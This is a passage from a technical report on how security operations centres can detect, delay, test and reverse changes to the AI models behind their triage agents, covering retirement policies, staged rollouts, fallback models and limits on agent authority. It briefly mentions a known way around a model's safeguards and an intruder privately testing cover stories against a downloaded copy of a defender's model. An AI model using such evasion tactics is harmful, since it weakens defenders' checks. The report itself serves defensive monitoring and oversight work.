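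Waiting for statistical significance makes little sense for errors this serious. A vendor could test for many variants of the few mistakes it fears most and investigate whenever the agent makes one. This would catch a change that makes a known mistake common, but it would not detect kinds of mistakes that nobody had thought to test for, and it could miss a change that causes a known mistake once in 1,000 alerts.

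### Watching refusals, verdicts and model names

An agent's ordinary output also contains signs of change, and recording them requires no extra requests to the model. Refusals are the simplest to count. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 emails a day and the model normally refuses to analyse five. If the refusals are independent, 15 or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 4,000, so one such day would justify an investigation. The vendor has to count both refusals signalled by a stop code and those written as ordinary text. It should also keep a separate count for suspected attacks, because a stricter safeguard would probably affect those most.

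The response mix is the share of alerts that the agent marks as harmless, marks as malicious, passes to an analyst or fails to finish. If a model change causes an agent to close 920 of 1,000 emails a day instead of 900, one day's rise is about twice the standard deviation expected from chance. Over a week, the excess of 140 emails is more than five times the standard deviation for the weekly total. The number of attacks also changes from week to week, so a phishing campaign could hide the shift or produce a similar one. Comparing alerts of the same type reduces this problem, and a canary set can help show whether the agent changed because its cases stay the same.

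The mix of verdicts can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, for example if the agent starts to miss 20 attacks and to flag 20 harmless emails. The number of tool calls per alert and the length of explanations may reveal some of these cases. A busy SOC produces 11,000 explanations in less than two weeks, which is enough for the kind of word-count test that Dima and colleagues describe. However, a change in the alerts could also alter the explanations.

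The model name in each response can reveal a fallback, but not a change that keeps the same name, such as the new classifier on Claude Fable 5. OpenAI has offered a finer identifier, `system_fingerprint`, which is supposed to show developers when the system behind a model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 readings of it between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings each time.

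Over two months, each of six model names returned between 37 and 223 different values for this field, and the values changed even for dated snapshots. No single value accounted for more than 19% of a model's readings, so an alarm tied to the field would go off constantly. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API does not include it. The many values do not prove that the models' behaviour kept changing. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o returned 129 values in those two months, but log-probability tracking had found no change in it between June and December 2025.

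None of these records shows whether a closed alert was harmless, so a SOC also needs people to check a random sample. In the example above, the changed agent closes 920 emails a day, and 20 of them are attacks. An analyst who reviewed 100 randomly chosen closed emails would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one attack. At three minutes per email, the review would take five hours.

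## Can customers delay, test or reverse a change?

A vendor that calls a model through a provider's API can usually put off a new version for months while testing it, and can return to the old version if the new one does badly. It can't go back once the provider retires the old version. Customers that buy a finished security agent have fewer of these options, and neither they nor the vendor can hold back a change to the safeguards or serving software around the model.

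### Retirement rules at five services

Customers can delay a change by requesting a snapshot by its exact name, but only until the provider retires that snapshot. The table compares five services, using documentation from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and *Model lifecycle* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft Foundry and AWS's Amazon Bedrock are cloud services that host models from several developers.

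| Service | Minimum notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | Fail |
| Google Gemini API | Two weeks for previews | In several recent cases, a newer model answers |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days; 30 for previews | Fail or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's setting |
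| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since September 7, 2026 | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | Fail |

Customers sometimes get less time than these minimums suggest. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it cites no such reason for GPT-4.1 in its list of retirements. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

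AWS says that models launched before September 2026 spend at least six months in a "Legacy" state before retirement. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku spent 34 days in that state in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, from October 10 until its retirement on November 13. AWS had already begun retiring the model in other regions in March.

Hosts can also retire the same snapshot on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on November 30, while AWS keeps it on Bedrock until April 8, 2027. Vendors already using the model on Bedrock therefore had four more months to test a replacement, but others could no longer move there because AWS closes Legacy models to new customers. The extra time may cost more, since AWS lets a model's developer raise the price for the last months of the Legacy period.

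A substitute model is harder for customers to notice than an error. Google says its stable models "usually don't change". On October 8, however, it redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6. Three weeks earlier, it had said that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. But since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements.

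Google's cloud platform sells the same models under firmer rules. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* page gives the model's earliest retirement date there as July 21, 2027, a year after its release. According to Google's list of versions, requests for a retired model there typically return an error.

A firm retirement date for a model is little help to a customer who can't use any of the replacements. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a family wellness app reports having to process the app's data in Canada. The recommended replacements appeared to run only in the US, in the EU or on a global service. A hospital's SOC with a similar rule would have to find another provider before the deadline.

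### Why the longest delay removes the way back

On Microsoft Foundry, customers can set a standard deployment to update to each new default version, to update only when its current version retires, or never to update, in which case it stops working at retirement. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default and keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date, so customers can switch back. Deployments that follow the default update within two weeks of the change, according to Microsoft's setup instructions.

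Switching before the current version retires gives a vendor time to reverse the change. If it switches two months early and the new version dismisses attacks that the old one caught, it can go back during those two months. Waiting until retirement may seem more cautious, but it removes that option because the old version is no longer available.

Automatic upgrades can also move customers to a version they could not test under the same conditions. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. It had not previously offered GPT-5.1 on standard deployments, so customers who wanted to try it first had to use another deployment type. Microsoft does not grant extensions, and it can retire a model on short notice because of a security problem.

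*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends manual upgrades for high-risk or regulated uses, upgrades when the current model version expires for important uses, and automatic upgrades for the rest. An agent that can isolate computers or close alerts belongs in the manual group. Someone then has to track the model's retirement date, because the deployment will stop working if nobody upgrades it by then.

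Foundry also offers a model router, which picks a model for each request. InfoQ (2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft added two models to the router's default pool and removed four, without changing the version number. Workloads on the default settings could then use models the customer had never evaluated. A customer can prevent this by restricting the router to a chosen set of models, which new models join only if the customer adds them.

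### What an exact name leaves open

Anthropic's guarantee for a snapshot does not cover the serving software or safeguards around it. Microsoft goes further for generally available models on Foundry, saying that the weights and APIs are fixed and that security patches to the serving software do not affect outputs. This promise is useful, but customers can't easily verify it. The hourly log-probability checks described earlier found one unexplained change in GPT-4o on Azure.

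None of the five services' version rules lets a customer request an earlier safeguard classifier, so a vendor that keeps the same model for a year may run it under several sets of safeguards. OpenAI warns that an alias for one of its specialised security models can lead to a different model over time, and that the model a customer gets depends on the access OpenAI has approved. Two vendors that request the same name may therefore get different models.

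Anthropic versions its API separately from its model snapshots. In the API version dated October 21, 2026, it removed the temperature setting for every model. A vendor that switched to this version but kept the same snapshot would get errors on any request that still set a temperature.

Vendors that watch only for "breaking changes" will miss most changes in behaviour. In a copy of its API reference, OpenAI classes differences in how snapshots respond to prompts as backwards-compatible and says developers should expect them. This classification makes sense for software, because the request still works and the reply has the same structure, but it does not help a SOC whose agent has started to interpret the same sign-in record differently.

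No model provider's promises cover the vendor's own prompt. To restore last month's agent, the vendor needs to have saved that month's prompt, tool descriptions, reasoning setting and output parser along with the model name. Restoring only the model could leave an old version running on instructions written for its successor, another combination that nobody has tested.

### A staged rollout for a security agent

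Nagvekar treats a model upgrade like a database upgrade. The team names an owner for each application and lists every deployment with its version and retirement date. It tests the new version offline, then sends it a small share of live traffic. The team keeps the old version running so it can redirect traffic without changing the software.

This order of work is sound, but the accompanying sample test is not enough for a security agent. The code scores two prewritten answers for relevance, support in the supplied text and harmful content. The new model never produces an answer, and none of the three scores would reveal a missed attack.

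#### Replay

The vendor first runs the new version on a canary set of past alerts with known verdicts. Finding problems and adjusting the prompt are easiest at this stage. Yu and colleagues found with GPT-5 Mini that the prompt can matter as much as the model.

The vendor should keep the test set and results outside the provider's tools. After announcing the change in June, OpenAI made its evaluation service read-only and scheduled it to shut down on November 30, 2026. Vendors that stored their tests there had to move them while several older models were also approaching retirement.

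#### Running both versions side by side

Next, the new version assesses live alerts alongside the old one. The software acts only on the old version's verdicts and records what the new version would have done. The new version's tools must be read-only, because an agent that cannot isolate a computer might still message an employee or edit a case file. Analysts should not see the new version's verdicts before they reach their own.

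Analysts then check the alerts on which the versions disagree. If a SOC receives 1,000 reported emails a day and the versions disagree on 2% of them, an analyst has 20 to check, which takes an hour at three minutes each. This check misses alerts that both versions get wrong, so the analyst also needs to check a sample of the alerts on which the versions agree.

The extra model calls cost little. Suppose each email takes 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a Barking Iguana blog post that cites AWS's price list, puts the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet late in the model's life at $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those rates, running the second version would cost $75 a day, or $1,050 for two weeks. Agents that make many calls per alert would cost more.

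This stage can't show everything the new version would do. If the old version isolates a computer, the intrusion stops, so the new version's response to later steps of the intrusion goes untested.

#### A small group

The vendor then lets the new version act for a few customers. In the earlier example, 1,000 customers each have 200 alerts a day, and a bad change raises the rate of wrong isolations from 0.1% to 2%. If only ten customers had the new version, their wrong isolations would rise from about 2 a day to about 40. The vendor would see the problem within a day, and 40 computers would lose their connection instead of 4,000.

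Missed attacks take much longer to appear. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, the group has two a day. To detect that the new version misses 10% of attacks instead of a well-established 5%, the vendor would need about 185 attacks, which would take three months, and it would have to learn of every miss. A side-by-side run across all 1,000 customers would give the new version 200 real attacks a day. Because the new version can't isolate anything during that run, the vendor can safely include every customer, but it has to start with a small group when it gives the new version authority to isolate.

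The vendor should set its stopping rules before it sees any results, because it might want to explain bad ones away. It needs separate limits for harmful actions and missed attacks, because a version that flags less will take fewer harmful actions but miss more attacks. Wrongly isolating a single critical server might be enough to stop the rollout. If the version stays within the limits, the vendor can expand the rollout to 100 customers and then to all of them, keeping the old version available until the rollout is complete.

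### Who can carry out each step

How much of this a customer can do depends on how it gets its agent.

| Step | Customer calls the model directly | Customer configures a vendor's product | Customer buys a closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the new version | Yes, until retirement | If the product offers a choice of model | Vendor decides |
| Replay past alerts | Yes | With a test agent, if the product accepts saved alerts | Staged alerts only |
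| Run both versions side by side | Yes | If it can create a second agent without authority to act | Vendor only |
| Start with a small group | Yes | By limiting the new agent to some users or alert types | Vendor only |
| Restore the old version | Yes, until retirement | While the vendor still offers it | Vendor only |
| Reduce response authority | Yes | Yes | Often, through permissions or by pausing the agent |

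The customer of a closed service therefore has strong control only over what the agent may do, and has to negotiate for any other control. It could ask the vendor for two weeks' notice, a place in a later rollout group and a record of which model version produced each verdict. Microsoft already phases model changes into its office software, so these requests are not unreasonable, though a small customer may have little bargaining power.

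A customer that calls the model directly can do everything in the table only if it has staff to label past alerts, maintain two deployments and investigate disagreements every few months. Many organisations buy a security agent because they lack such staff.

### Anthropic's staging after the 2026 regressions

Providers can gradually roll out changes that their customers never see. After three changes made Claude Code worse, Anthropic promised broader tests and gradual releases. It also said it would test every prompt change separately on each model and continue the line-by-line ablations that had exposed the length limit. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and it added a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable.

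Anthropic also told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were meant for. Under this rule, older models would not have received the length limit, which Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7.

The waiting period and the gradual release could shorten the search for a cause. When Anthropic was looking for the bug that deleted old reasoning, a gradual release would have let it compare affected users with users who didn't have the bug.

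To catch the bug from session data, somebody would have had to compare sessions that users resumed after a long break, because an average over all sessions could have hidden it. Anthropic has since tested whether an automated code reviewer would have caught the bug. When given the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found it but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, and Anthropic already knew where to look.

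Anthropic has promised these measures for Claude Code but has not published results showing how well they work. The measures also give customers no control. A security vendor that builds on the Claude Agent SDK may be in the first or last group to get a change, and Anthropic's announcement does not offer it a choice.

### Actions outlast the version that took them

Restoring the old version affects only the alerts that arrive afterwards. Computers the agent isolated remain cut off, disabled accounts stay disabled, and closed alerts stay closed until somebody reopens them. If the agent writes detection rules or keeps notes for later cases, the restored version may keep using the rules and notes that the faulty version wrote.

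Suppose a faulty version closes 920 emails a day for four days, including 20 attacks each day. The SOC then has 3,680 closed emails, 80 of them attacks. If it kept the evidence, it can run them all through the restored version and send the suspicious ones to analysts. If that version catches every attack and raises no false alarms, the analysts have four hours of work, at three minutes per email. If the old version is gone and the SOC has no other screening tool it trusts, reading all 3,680 would take them 184 hours. In either case, intruders may already have used the access they gained through some of the attacks.

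A customer can limit such damage by reducing the agent's authority during a change. For the first week, the agent might need approval to isolate any computer, or be allowed to isolate one a day without approval. In the earlier example, the one-a-day limit prevented most of the wrong isolations on a bad day. The agent could also recommend closing alerts instead of closing them itself, at least for the types of alert where a miss would be most serious.

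This slows containment and gives analysts more work, which is hard to justify for months but reasonable for a week. A week would have covered OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update but not the Claude Code bug, which lasted 15 days.

For workflows that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed tool call, pause risky ones for human approval and "fail closed" (block the action) when review is unavailable. A SOC should apply the last rule with care, because if the agent proposes isolating a computer that an intruder controls and nobody is awake to approve it, the intruder stays connected. For a few clear-cut threats, it may be safer to let the agent isolate the computer immediately and have a person review the decision in the morning.

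Permanent limits, such as a daily cap or a list of servers the agent may never touch, apply even when a change is silent, while temporary limits work only for changes the customer knows about.

### Running an open-weight model

A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can leave the weights, safeguards and serving software unchanged for as long as it likes. No provider can suspend the customer's account or redirect its requests during an incident. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this way when hosted models blocked its investigation.

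Renting an open-weight model from a cloud service gives customers much less control than running their own copy, because the provider can change the service even when the model is public. AWS plans to remove Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM 4.7 from Bedrock on March 30, 2027. Most of the changes that log-probability tracking detected were also in hosted open-weight models.

The customer also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. It needs enough hardware for its busiest days, and some of that hardware sits idle on quiet ones. It has to patch its serving software, and because a patch can change the model's output, the customer has to run the same tests as any other vendor. The strongest open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones.

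Another weakness of a frozen public model is that intruders can download it too. Canale's simulated attacker often needed several attempts to find a cover story that worked, and each failure risked alerting the defenders. An intruder with a copy of the same model could test cover stories in private, although the tests would be imperfect without the SOC's prompt.

### A second provider and automatic fallback

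A second model provider protects against an outage, a suspension or a sudden withdrawal like that of Claude Fable 5. It gives less protection against wrong verdicts, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The vendor has to write and test a prompt for each model, repeat the tests whenever either model changes, and get customers' permission to send their data to another company.

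A vendor can lose access to a backup model it isn't using. Once a model enters the Legacy state on Bedrock, AWS may remove a customer's access after 15 days of inactivity. In September, Google limited its 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. A vendor that sends part of its canary set to the backup every week would keep its access and find out whether the backup's verdicts were still good.

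Automatic fallback keeps an agent running when the main model fails. But if a safeguard blocked the main model, the fallback model gets the alerts with the most suspicious evidence. During a real intrusion, the vendor might then rely on a model it had tested only on ordinary emails, or never tested on triage at all.

A fallback model can also fail for simpler reasons. It may come from the same provider and be blocked by the same safeguard. The vendor's software may misread the format of its replies. If it accepts less text than the main model, the software may cut the evidence short, possibly leaving out an important log entry.

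It is safer to name one fallback model, test it on hard cases, and have it send its verdicts to an analyst, labelled with the model's name, rather than act on them. During a long outage the analyst's queue would grow quickly, so the vendor might let the fallback model close the kinds of alert it handled well in tests.

### What waiting costs

Delaying an update can weaken security as well as add expense, because some updates stop misuse. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July blocked a known way around its safeguards. If customers had been able to postpone it, those who did would have left that route open. Providers have good reason not to let customers choose the old safeguards, because attackers would choose them too.

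Other updates improve detection, as Claude Opus 5 appeared to do in Elastic's test, and still others fix faults. Developers got OpenAI's fix for the GPT-6 image bug without doing anything. If OpenAI had frozen everything behind the model names, developers would have had the bug until they moved to a new model.

A rough calculation shows how long an update is worth testing before it is installed. Suppose a SOC receives 100 malicious emails a day, and a typical new version catches two more of them than the old one. One update in ten is bad and misses 20 more a day than the old version for the four days it takes to notice and reverse it. If the SOC installs every update immediately, each bad one causes 80 extra missed attacks, which averages 8 per update.

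In this invented example, waiting two weeks before every update forgoes about 25 catches on average, more than the 8 misses it could prevent. A three-day test forgoes about 5, so it is worthwhile if it finds more than two-thirds of the bad updates. The figures leave out wrong isolations, and including them would strengthen the case for more testing. The two-week wait would also be worthwhile if bad updates went unnoticed for a month instead of four days.

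The right delay also depends on the kind of update. A new model that is expected to improve triage slightly can go through every stage. An update that counters a technique intruders are already using should go live within hours, but until the vendor finishes the replay, it can withhold the agent's authority to isolate computers and close alerts.
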